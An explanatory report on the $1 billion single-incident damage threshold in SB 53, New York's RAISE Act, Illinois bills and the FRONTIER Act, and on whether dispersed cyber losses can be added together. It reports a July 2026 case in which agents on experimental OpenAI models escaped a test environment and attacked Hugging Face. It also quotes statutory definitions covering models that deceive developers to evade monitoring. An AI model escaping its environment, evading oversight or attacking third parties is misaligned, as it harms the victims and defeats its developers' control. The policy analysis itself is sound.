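# Monetary damage thresholds in frontier AI laws and the counting of dispersed cyber losses

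## How a dollar figure works in frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies behind the largest general-purpose AI models. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted one, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Each law centres on catastrophic risk, which it defines partly as more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The dollar figure is a damage threshold, meaning that the definition covers a harm, or the risk of one, only if the damage exceeds that sum. The laws also apply a single-incident test, under which only losses from the same incident count towards the sum.

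The test is easy to picture for an explosion at a chemical plant but fits cyber losses less well. These often come from thousands of small intrusions, or from one attack that spreads through many firms, which makes it unclear what counts as one incident and who is supposed to total the losses. Losses from AI-enabled crime could in principle pass $1 billion in a year without any single incident coming near that figure.

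California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), is the model for the other two, which repeat its definition almost word for word. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The $500 million threshold measures company size, not damage.

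### The definition of catastrophic risk

The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, refers to "a foreseeable and material risk". The act doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a foreseeable risk is one that a reasonable person could have anticipated, and a material risk is one large enough to matter to a decision. The act sets no time period and no minimum probability, though a one-in-ten chance that a model will contribute to a $2 billion loss would presumably qualify and a one-in-a-billion chance presumably would not.

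To meet the causation requirement, the risk must be that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of the model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only cause, or even the main one. Its contribution could be material even if a human left a server unprotected and ordinary malware did the encrypting. The text leaves open how large the contribution must be.

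The harm must be either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. A cyberattack that physically hurts nobody can therefore qualify only by exceeding the dollar threshold. Property includes intangible property but excludes a fall in the value of shares. The harm must also arise from a single incident, a phrase the act does not define.

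During that incident, the model must also be doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting on its own in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack in the second group counts only if the model carried it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so an intrusion that a criminal closely directs does not count, however large the losses.

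Three exclusions further narrow the definition. The first covers risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which mostly restates the causation requirement.

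### What the definition triggers

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk triggers duties to plan, publish and report. The law does not forbid a company from building or releasing a model that poses such a risk.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

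Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers only have to include basic information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

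Incident reporting is the duty most closely tied to actual losses. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The office runs a portal for these reports, which is also open to the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed bill, sets the same deadline and also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

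| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having grounds to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having grounds to believe that an incident occurred |
| Report due if there is imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
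| Who may sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The penalties apply to missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and departures from the company's own framework, whether or not any loss results. In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported this as a possible breach of SB 53, which would not require proof that the omission cost anyone money. California's penalty clause also covers only large developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no civil penalty under the act if they don't.

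These texts give victims no claim for damages. New York's and Illinois's expressly rule out a private right of action, and California's provides none for people harmed by a model, though employees who suffer retaliation for whistleblowing can sue. Victims keep any claims they have under other law, such as negligence. The $1 billion figure is therefore part of a definition and doesn't determine what anyone owes. A large developer in California that concealed a $2 billion loss would face a penalty of at most $1 million for failing to report it, or 0.05 percent of the damage.

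The $1 billion threshold is also fairly rigid. AGORA's text of the act directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk". The act also does not adjust the $1 billion for inflation.

### Two estimates of the same sum

Someone has to apply the billion-dollar line at two quite different moments.

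The first is before release, when the developer has to judge whether the model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. For cyberattacks, that means judging whether a loss above $1 billion from one incident is foreseeable. The act leaves the method to the company. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and simply required developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage such risks. A company could apparently comply by testing how well its model hacks and choosing a level of skill that it regards as dangerous, without writing down an estimate in dollars. A forecast that turns out wrong is not in itself a violation, since the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

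The second moment comes after an event. One kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Where nobody has died or suffered serious injury, applying those words means determining whether the damage has passed $1 billion. The developer has to make this judgment first, and is badly placed to add up the losses and establish what caused them. It may have logs of what its model did, but the losses are recorded in the books of the victims and their insurers, who have no duty under SB 53 to send the developer anything.

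Timing makes this harder because the full cost of an attack may take months to emerge, while California's deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". If losses pass the threshold six months after the attack, the sensible reading is that the 15 days start when the developer learns that they have, though the text is not explicit. New York's wording handles this better because the 72-hour period can begin once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer would not need a final tally.

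The phrase "materialization of a catastrophic risk" is also ambiguous. Suppose a company had judged its model capable of contributing to a $3 billion loss, and an attack of that kind then did only $200 million of damage. The more natural reading is that the harm itself has to pass the threshold, because otherwise the figure would have little effect on the reporting rule, but one could argue that the risk materialized on a smaller scale. Oddly, a $2 billion loss that nobody could have foreseen might not be reportable under this category at all, since the definition covers only foreseeable risks.

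### Reportable events without a dollar figure

SB 53 lists three other critical safety incidents, and none of them requires a finding about money:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), if it results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
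- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A single injury is enough for the first two, but no amount of property loss is. The online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the condition of death or bodily injury. The third requires no harm, but it refers to catastrophic risk, so the billion-dollar figure is one of the two measures of how dangerous the deception was.

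The act's whistleblower chapter, at section 1107 of the Labor Code, defines critical safety incidents more broadly. It includes theft of model weights that results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, with no minimum amount. The chapter uses this definition only to determine who is a "covered employee", namely someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. The broader wording therefore protects more employees from retaliation but does not expand what the company must report to the state.

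This gap became visible in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later court filing as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. The conduct seems to clearly fit the definition, since models that had evaded their developer's control carried out an apparently unsupervised cyberattack, but the required harm was missing. The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

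OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and in August it asked California to amend the law. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the proposal would cover models still in training or evaluation. It would also define serious incidents without using a dollar figure, by conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

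When the state sued in November, the caption of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Two days later, the Governor of California published *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which sets out recommendations, not yet law, that include expanded incident reporting.

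### Dispersed and cascading losses

The Hugging Face attack was one event with little reported damage. A damage threshold is harder to apply when the damage is large but comes in pieces, which can happen in two ways.

Dispersed losses are many small losses, spread over many victims and often over months. If a model, acting unsupervised, breaks into 40,000 small businesses over a year and steals $30,000 from each, the total is $1.2 billion, but each victim's loss is less than 1/30,000 of the threshold. A cascading loss spreads from the first victims to others through software, suppliers or customers. If a model plants malicious code in an update to a widely used accounting program, and 2,000 companies that install it lose $600,000 each while their systems are down, the total is again $1.2 billion. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread from a compromised update of this kind.

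Adding separate losses together to see whether they pass a threshold is called aggregation. In the accounting example, all the losses trace back to one act, the poisoned update, which a court could plausibly treat as the single incident. The 40,000 thefts share a model, a method and perhaps an instruction that someone gave the model at the start. If that makes them one incident, their combined losses exceed the threshold by $200 million, but if each break-in is its own incident, the largest loss that counts is $30,000.

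## How the bills' wording changed from related incidents to a single incident

California's first frontier AI bill, in 2024, expressly counted the damage from related cyberattacks together, and a July 2025 draft of SB 53 still did so in different words. By September 5, 2025, a little over three weeks before the governor signed SB 53, only the phrase "a single incident" remained in the bill. New York and Illinois then adopted that phrase, and a federal bill introduced in July 2026 appears to use it too.

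### SB 1047 and related incidents

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on February 7, 2024. It was much stricter than SB 53. The bill would have required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". Developers who could not would have had to take specified precautions and hold off training while there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use the capability to cause critical harm.

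The introduced text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a hazardous capability by reference to harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. Two of them had a damage threshold of $500 million:

- damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "via a single incident or multiple related incidents";
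- damage by a model that autonomously does something that would violate California's Penal Code if a human did it.

The definition also covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and any other threat of "comparable severity".

The wording on related incidents applied only to attacks on critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. It would cover attacks on a hundred water utilities but probably not on a hundred dental practices. The clause on autonomous crime needed no such wording because it did not limit the number of incidents.

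In the earlier example of an unsupervised model that steals $30,000 from each of 40,000 small businesses, the $1.2 billion total would plausibly have counted under SB 1047 as damage from autonomous crime, even though few of the businesses are critical infrastructure. If criminals had directed the model throughout, the thefts could have qualified only as a threat of comparable severity, which is a much less certain argument. SB 1047 therefore broadly allowed losses to be added together, but covered human-directed crime against ordinary firms less clearly.

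The bill still mentioned related incidents in June 2024, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described cyberattack damage "occurring either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". Both houses passed the bill at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), referred instead to a model that carries out, or gives precise instructions for, "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure.

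This shifted the emphasis slightly, because the plural described how the damage came about in February but what the model did or explained in August. If a gang obtained one set of instructions and used it against 300 utilities, the February wording would plainly cover the attacks as 300 related incidents. The August wording covers them less clearly, since the model explained only one attack. But the clause also referred to damage resulting from "cyberattacks" in the plural, so the losses would probably still have counted together.

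The August text also relaxed the condition on autonomous crime. The model only had to act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which could cover a crime that a person supervised occasionally. SB 53 as enacted covers such crimes only if the model acts with "no meaningful" oversight.

SB 1047 also relied less on the damage threshold in incident reporting. A developer would have had to report an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several listed ways, such as the theft of model weights or a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. No one would have had to show that losses had already reached $500 million. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

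Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In the passages of his veto message that the Assembly committee later quoted, he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not criticize the $500 million figure or the rule that related attacks count together.

### What changed in SB 53 between July and September 2025

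After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener drew on that report for his next bill, SB 53, which replaced SB 1047's restrictions on training and release with disclosure duties.

*SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025, describes the July 8 version of the bill. That version defined catastrophic risk partly as more than $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability". In ordinary legal usage, a scheme is a plan, often a dishonest one, and a course of conduct is a series of acts with some continuity of purpose. Either term could cover thousands of separate intrusions.

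The July version was also broader than SB 1047 because one of its dangerous capabilities was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It did not require the target to be critical infrastructure or the model to act alone, so the 40,000 thefts could have counted as one scheme even if criminals had directed every step. Of the California versions, it was the best suited to covering dispersed AI-enabled crime, although its threshold was twice SB 1047's.

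Most of that reach was gone by September.

| | July 8, 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage threshold | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Kind of damage | "damage to rights in money or property" | "damage to, or loss of, property" |
| Loss of equity value | No exclusion in the definition | Excluded |
| Losses that count together | Those from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Those from "a single incident" |
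| Model's part in a cyberattack | Conducts it or assists in it | Carries it out with no meaningful human oversight |
| When the developer must report a loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | If it causes death or bodily injury |

Legislators made these changes in stages. The committee's July paper printed amendments that lowered the casualty figure to 50, introduced the new property wording and defined property as "tangible or intangible". Staff said the marked-up text included "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments" and did not discuss why the casualty figure should be halved. The bare phrase "a single incident" and the exclusion for equity appear in the September 5 version, which the same committee analyzed for a September 11 hearing in a second paper titled *SB 53* (2025).

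Some edits widened the definition. Halving the casualty figure brought in smaller disasters, and adding "loss of" made it clearer that stolen property counts as well as damaged property. But the narrowing edits seem far more important for cyber losses.

The removal of "assist" may matter as much as the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct". A year-long fraud campaign run by people with a model's help would still fall outside the definition if only the scheme wording had survived, because people supervised it. It would probably also fall outside if only "assist" had survived, because it was not a single incident. To cover dispersed crime of this kind, a legislature would have to reverse both edits.

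The reporting rule also lost two requirements that were in the July version. The first would have made developers report a loss of control that damaged rights in money or property, with no minimum amount. This would have given the state a better case for requiring a report of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although the state would still have had to show that access to five customer datasets damaged such rights. The second would have made developers report when a model first reached a danger threshold that they had set themselves, which needed no estimate of anyone's losses.

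The definition of catastrophic risk would also have affected fines more under the July amendments than it does under the enacted version. The amendments capped the fine for a knowing violation at $100,000 if the violation created no material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk. If it did create such a risk, the cap was $1 million for the first such violation and $10 million for each later one. Counting dispersed losses together could therefore have raised the maximum fine for a first knowing violation from $100,000 to $1 million. The enacted version caps fines at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity.

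### No recorded reason for the narrower wording

In the September analysis, committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and listed thirteen examples, including the removal of audits, the higher revenue threshold and the lower maximum fine. The list does not name the change to the incident wording. The closest entry is a general one about "narrowing and refining various definitions", with the merger of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" as its example.

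The industry letter that the September analysis quotes does not mention the incident wording. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet complained that:

- the bill looked at the size of the developer instead of the risk of the model;
- it overlooked companies that modify other companies' models;
- it put trade secrets at risk;
- it duplicated existing whistleblower law;
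- its penalties were too steep and its reporting deadline too rigid.

Anthropic's letter in support does not discuss the wording either. It describes catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages".

The September record therefore does not show who asked for the change or why. Two explanations seem plausible, though no direct evidence supports either.

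The change to a single incident may have been a by-product of redrafting. The old sentence ended with the words "involving a dangerous capability". When the drafters dropped that term, they had to rewrite this part of the sentence to list the model's conduct directly, and "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following" is tidier than a version with three nouns. If so, the drafters may not have considered dispersed losses at all.

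Alternatively, developers may have wanted a clearer limit. A course of conduct can run for a year and become visible only in hindsight, which can make a 15-day reporting deadline hard to meet. The trade groups objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, and they asked for a "brightline threshold" in the whistleblower provisions. Both points fit a preference for narrow, easily identified events, but neither was about this phrase.

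The deletion could matter in court. When a legislature removes words from a bill before passing it, courts often infer that it did not want the law to cover what those words described. On that reasoning, a scheme made up of many incidents falls outside SB 53. A lawyer could reply that the drafters thought "incident" was broad enough to include a scheme, and that an unexplained edit is weak evidence of intent. The narrower reading still seems stronger, because the earlier draft listed incidents, schemes and courses of conduct as alternatives. This suggests that the drafters saw a difference between them, and the final text kept only incidents, the narrowest of the three.

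### How New York and Illinois took over the wording

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before the California committee met in July 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it the following year, and she signed the amended act on March 27, 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the two versions.

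The original act's term "critical harm" covered weapons-related or autonomous conduct by a model that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or that did $1 billion or more in damage. According to Cooley, the amendments added the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. One could therefore reasonably argue that the 40,000 thefts by an unsupervised model would have counted under the original act, at their full value of $1.2 billion, but under the amended act they count only if they are all one incident.

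The amending bill repealed and replaced the original article. The New York State Senate's text has the same operative words as California's, "damage to, or loss of, property arising from a single incident", and a separate section excludes loss of equity value. The text also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for an alleged harm. That could help a developer after a cyberattack, when the victims' own security and other people's software are likely to have contributed.

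New York adopted the single-incident test largely because it was already law in California. Cooley presents most of the amendments to New York's act as an effort to align it with California's SB 53, and describes the new framework requirements, including the term "catastrophic risk", as copied from that law. Alignment is not an argument for the test itself, and California adopted the wording without a recorded explanation.

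The amendments also removed the original act's prohibition on large developers deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York therefore narrowed the definition while weakening the rules that depend on it, roughly as California had done between SB 1047 and SB 53. This is a little surprising, because the usual reason for a high and narrow threshold is to keep a severe rule from applying too often. That reason is weaker when the rule mainly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents.

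Illinois adopted California's wording directly. The engrossed text of Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the basis of the state's frontier AI law, has the same dollar amount, casualty figure and reference to "a single incident".

Uniformity lets developers use one assessment of catastrophic risk in all three states. But anyone who thinks the test misses dispersed losses now has three statutes to amend, and the first state to amend its own would break the alignment New York's legislators sought.

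### An Illinois bill that used $1 billion to limit liability

An Illinois bill also used the same sum, but for almost the opposite purpose. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444 (SB 3444), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on February 4, 2026. Under that text, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. It could meet the publication conditions in other ways, such as by agreeing to be bound by certain European Union requirements.

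To be critical, a harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in "damages to rights in property." The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human committed it. The definition did not include the word "incident" or an adjustment for inflation.

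Passing $1 billion in damage helps trigger a developer's duties under SB 53, whereas SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability only for losses above that amount. Suppose that, under SB 3444, an unsupervised model did $900 million of damage because its developer had been careless but not reckless. The victims could sue for negligence because the harm fell below the threshold. If the damage were $1.1 billion and the developer had met the publication conditions, the victims could recover nothing from it.

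Adding losses together would also have had the opposite effect under SB 3444. Because the bill's definition set no limit on the number of incidents, a developer could have argued that 40,000 thefts of $30,000 together made up one critical harm of $1.2 billion, and so defeated every victim's claim. A single-incident test, which narrows developers' duties under SB 53, would have protected victims under SB 3444 by treating each theft separately. Whether losses should be added together therefore depends on what the law does once the total passes the threshold.

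The frontier AI law that Illinois enacted in 2026 came from SB 315 instead.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four colleagues introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes the bill as part of a broader framework called the Great American AI Act.

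According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable risks of a model causing more than 50 deaths, or property damage above $1 billion, "in a single incident". If that summary is accurate, a national proposal has adopted California's test with the same numbers.

The definition would matter more under the federal bill than under the state laws. According to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a federal secretary could issue orders restricting a frontier model when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per day. The summary calls this power "the exclusive means" by which any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If a model were draining thousands of small bank accounts, the secretary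 might therefore have no power under the bill to restrict it unless the thefts formed a single incident, even if the expected total was far above $1 billion. Other federal powers, such as criminal law, would presumably remain available against the people involved.

The bill would also make it harder for states to correct the wording. According to a summary from Trahan's office, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. If California restored the words "scheme, or course of conduct" after the bill became law, developers could argue that the state had imposed a new obligation, because their existing duties would cover more risks. They could raise the same objection if California adopted OpenAI's proposal to define serious incidents without a dollar figure.

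The FRONTIER Act is not law, and its definition could easily change before any vote. *US HB9925* (2026), the bill's page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, lists it as pending after referral to the House Committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17, 2026, that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published on September 15, described consensus as elusive, with President Trump still opposed to regulation.

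### Where the sums come from and how they can change

The table below lists the main versions by date. For SB 1047, it gives the clause on cyberattacks.

| Bill | Date | Sum | Kind of damage | Incident wording | Inflation adjustment in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, introduced | February 7, 2024 | At least $500 million | Damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | "a single incident or multiple related incidents" | None |
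| SB 1047, passed but vetoed | August 2024 | At least $500 million | Damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" | Yearly from 2026 |
| SB 53, amended | July 8, 2025 | More than $1 billion | "damage to rights in money or property" | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | None |
| SB 53, enacted | September 29, 2025 | More than $1 billion | "damage to, or loss of, property" | "a single incident" | None |
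| RAISE Act, original | Signed December 2025 | At least $1 billion | Damages | No single-incident requirement | None reported |
| Illinois SB 3444, introduced | February 4, 2026 | At least $1 billion | "damages to rights in property" | None | None |
| RAISE Act, amended | March 27, 2026 | More than $1 billion | "damage to, or loss of, property" | "a single incident" | None |
| Illinois SB 315, engrossed | 2026 | More than $1 billion | "damage to, or loss of, property" | "a single incident" | None |
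| FRONTIER Act, introduced | July 23, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Property damage | "a single incident" | None reported |

Neither $500 million nor $1 billion seems to come from a published calculation. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* restates $500 million without explaining it, and the September 2025 analysis does the same for $1 billion. Committee staff came closest to giving a reason in the July analysis of SB 53, where they wrote that the "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". That explains why the figure should be large, but $300 million or $3 billion would fit the remark equally well.

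Inflation cannot explain the doubling either, because the July 2025 draft of SB 53 came less than a year and a half after SB 1047 was introduced. Legislators may have taken the figure from the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed by then, but this explanation does not appear in the committee papers.

Legislators also seem not to have derived the casualty and monetary thresholds from a common scale. The July draft set them at 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion, or $10 million per person. The enacted law halved the casualty figure to 50 but kept the $1 billion, which raised the ratio to $20 million per person. If legislators had started from a set value for a life or a serious injury, they would presumably have changed both numbers. They more likely chose two round numbers that each sounded catastrophic.

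Under SB 1047, the state would have adjusted the $500 million threshold every year from January 1, 2026, in line with California's consumer price index, rounding to the nearest $100. With inflation at 3 percent a year, the threshold would have reached about $672 million after ten adjustments. SB 53 fixes its threshold at $1 billion, which at the same rate would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. Inflation would therefore gradually widen SB 53's definition, whereas the change to a single incident narrowed it.

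For dispersed losses, the rule on which losses count together matters far more than the dollar threshold or its indexation. At 3 percent a year, a theft of $30,000 would take about 350 years to grow into a loss of $1 billion.

The working group behind SB 53 had recommended letting policymakers "update specific quantitative values" as the technology changed, and even replace the metrics. The recommendation concerned the thresholds that decide which models and developers a law covers. California's legislators applied it only to those thresholds, so the Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover the damage figure.

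New York and Illinois have broader reviews. From 2028, the new office within New York's Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any", according to the New York State Senate's text. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill requires a similar report by January 1, 2029. Recommendations in either report could include a different sum or a rule that counts related incidents together, but the state's legislature would have to enact them. New York's office also has broad power to make rules under the act, as Cooley notes, so it might be able to issue guidance on what counts as one incident without new legislation, as long as the guidance fits the act's wording.

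## What counts as property damage and as one incident

A cyberattack could cost its victims well over $1 billion and still not meet SB 53's damage threshold, because only "damage to, or loss of, property" from a single incident counts. The act doesn't define damage, loss or incident. A court would have to interpret those words using general California law, and perhaps insurance disputes over similar phrases.

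The enacted text is narrower than some summaries of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for instance, describes the threshold as $1 billion in "economic damages", which would include almost any cost of an attack. Under the enacted text, the usual kinds of cyber loss fall roughly into the following categories.

| Kind of loss | Does it count towards the $1 billion? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
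| Stolen money | Plainly yes | The owner has lost property |
| Ransom | Almost certainly yes | The victim loses money through extortion |
| Destroyed data | Almost certainly yes | Property can be intangible |
| Encrypted data | Open, probably yes | Whether locking data away damages it |
| Copied data | Open, probably no | Whether the owner still has usable data |
| Repair costs | Yes for damaged systems, otherwise doubtful | Whether anything needed repair |
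| Business interruption | Open | Whether lost income is a loss of property |
| Customers' losses | Yes if their own data or systems suffered, otherwise doubtful | Whose property the attack damaged |
| Fallen share prices | Plainly no | The act excludes loss of equity value |

### Stolen money, ransom and share prices

Stolen money is the clearest case of property damage. Under section 28 of the California Code of Civil Procedure, which dates from 1872, a person injures property by "taking, withholding, deteriorating, or destroying it". A model that empties a bank account has taken property. A bank balance is technically a debt that the bank owes its customer, but section 655 of the California Civil Code includes "all obligations" among the things a person can own. SB 53 also lists theft among the kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, so it would be strange to exclude stolen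 money.

Ransom payments are nearly as clear a case, though a developer might object that the victim chose to pay. SB 53 lists extortion next to theft, and extortion in California law means obtaining property with consent that the extortionist forced from the victim.

How much of the loss counts is less certain. Under section 3336 of the Civil Code, the usual compensation for wrongfully taking someone's property is its value at the time, with interest, plus fair payment for the time and money the owner properly spent pursuing it. Suppose a thief takes $980 million from a bank, which then spends $50 million tracing it. The bank's loss is $1.03 billion by the Civil Code's measure, which is above the threshold, but the stolen money alone is below it. SB 53 doesn't adopt that measure or specify whether money the victim later recovers still counts.

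A fall in share price doesn't count as property damage. If an attack does $200 million of damage and the victim's market value drops by $3 billion, only the $200 million counts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this exclusion among the amendments that narrowed the bill. The exclusion mentions only equity, so it doesn't cover a fall in the price of bonds or cryptocurrency. Still, a price drop without any theft or damage is hard to describe as property damage.

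### Destroyed, encrypted and copied data

Insurance cases about lost data appear to weigh against counting it as property damage under SB 53. In the California Court of Appeal's *Ward Ins. v. Employers Ins.* (2003), an insurance agency had lost its client database during an update, apparently because an operator pressed the delete key. The agency spent $53,586.83 restoring the data and put its lost income and productivity at $209,442.80. Its policy covered "direct physical loss", and the insurer paid only $5,000. The court sided with the insurer, reasoning that a database is organized information, which nobody can touch, and that the agency had not lost the disk or other medium that held it.

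A lawyer could quote the same opinion to argue that data losses count under SB 53. The court put data outside the policy because data is intangible, and SB 53 expressly counts intangible property. The lawyer could also quote a 2002 federal ruling, cited in the opinion, that data, software and systems are not tangible property. That case involved customers who blamed America Online's software for crashing their computers.

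A developer could argue that the damage must still be physical. In *Another Planet Entertainment, LLC v. Vigilant Insurance Company*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2024) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that "direct physical loss or damage" requires a physical alteration of the property. That policy contained the word "physical", which SB 53 does not. But the opinion also describes *Doyle v. Fireman's Fund*, a 2018 case about a collector who had paid close to $18 million for counterfeit wine. His policy covered "direct and accidental loss or damage" without the word "physical", but an appeals court still required physical loss or damage, reasoning that property insurance protects the wine and not the collector's finances.

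The argument from *Doyle* is weak when applied to data because it rests on why people buy property insurance, and SB 53 is not an insurance policy. Requiring physical damage would also give the word "intangible" almost no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

Encryption raises a slightly different problem, because ransomware usually leaves the data on the disk in scrambled form. Insurers have won a comparable case, described in Guerrero's opinion, in which a clinic switched off its MRI scanner's magnet for roof repairs and could not restart it. An appeals court found that being unable to turn it back on was not a physical loss. That case is much less relevant without a physical requirement, and "withholding" in section 28 describes ransomware rather well.

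The California Supreme Court's decision in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) supports the same conclusion. For trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, the court required some injury to the property or to the owner's rights in it. It accepted that this could include impairing a computer's functioning or depriving the owner of its use for a substantial time. Locking someone's data therefore probably counts as property damage, although a victim who restores everything from a backup overnight may have little loss to add to the total.

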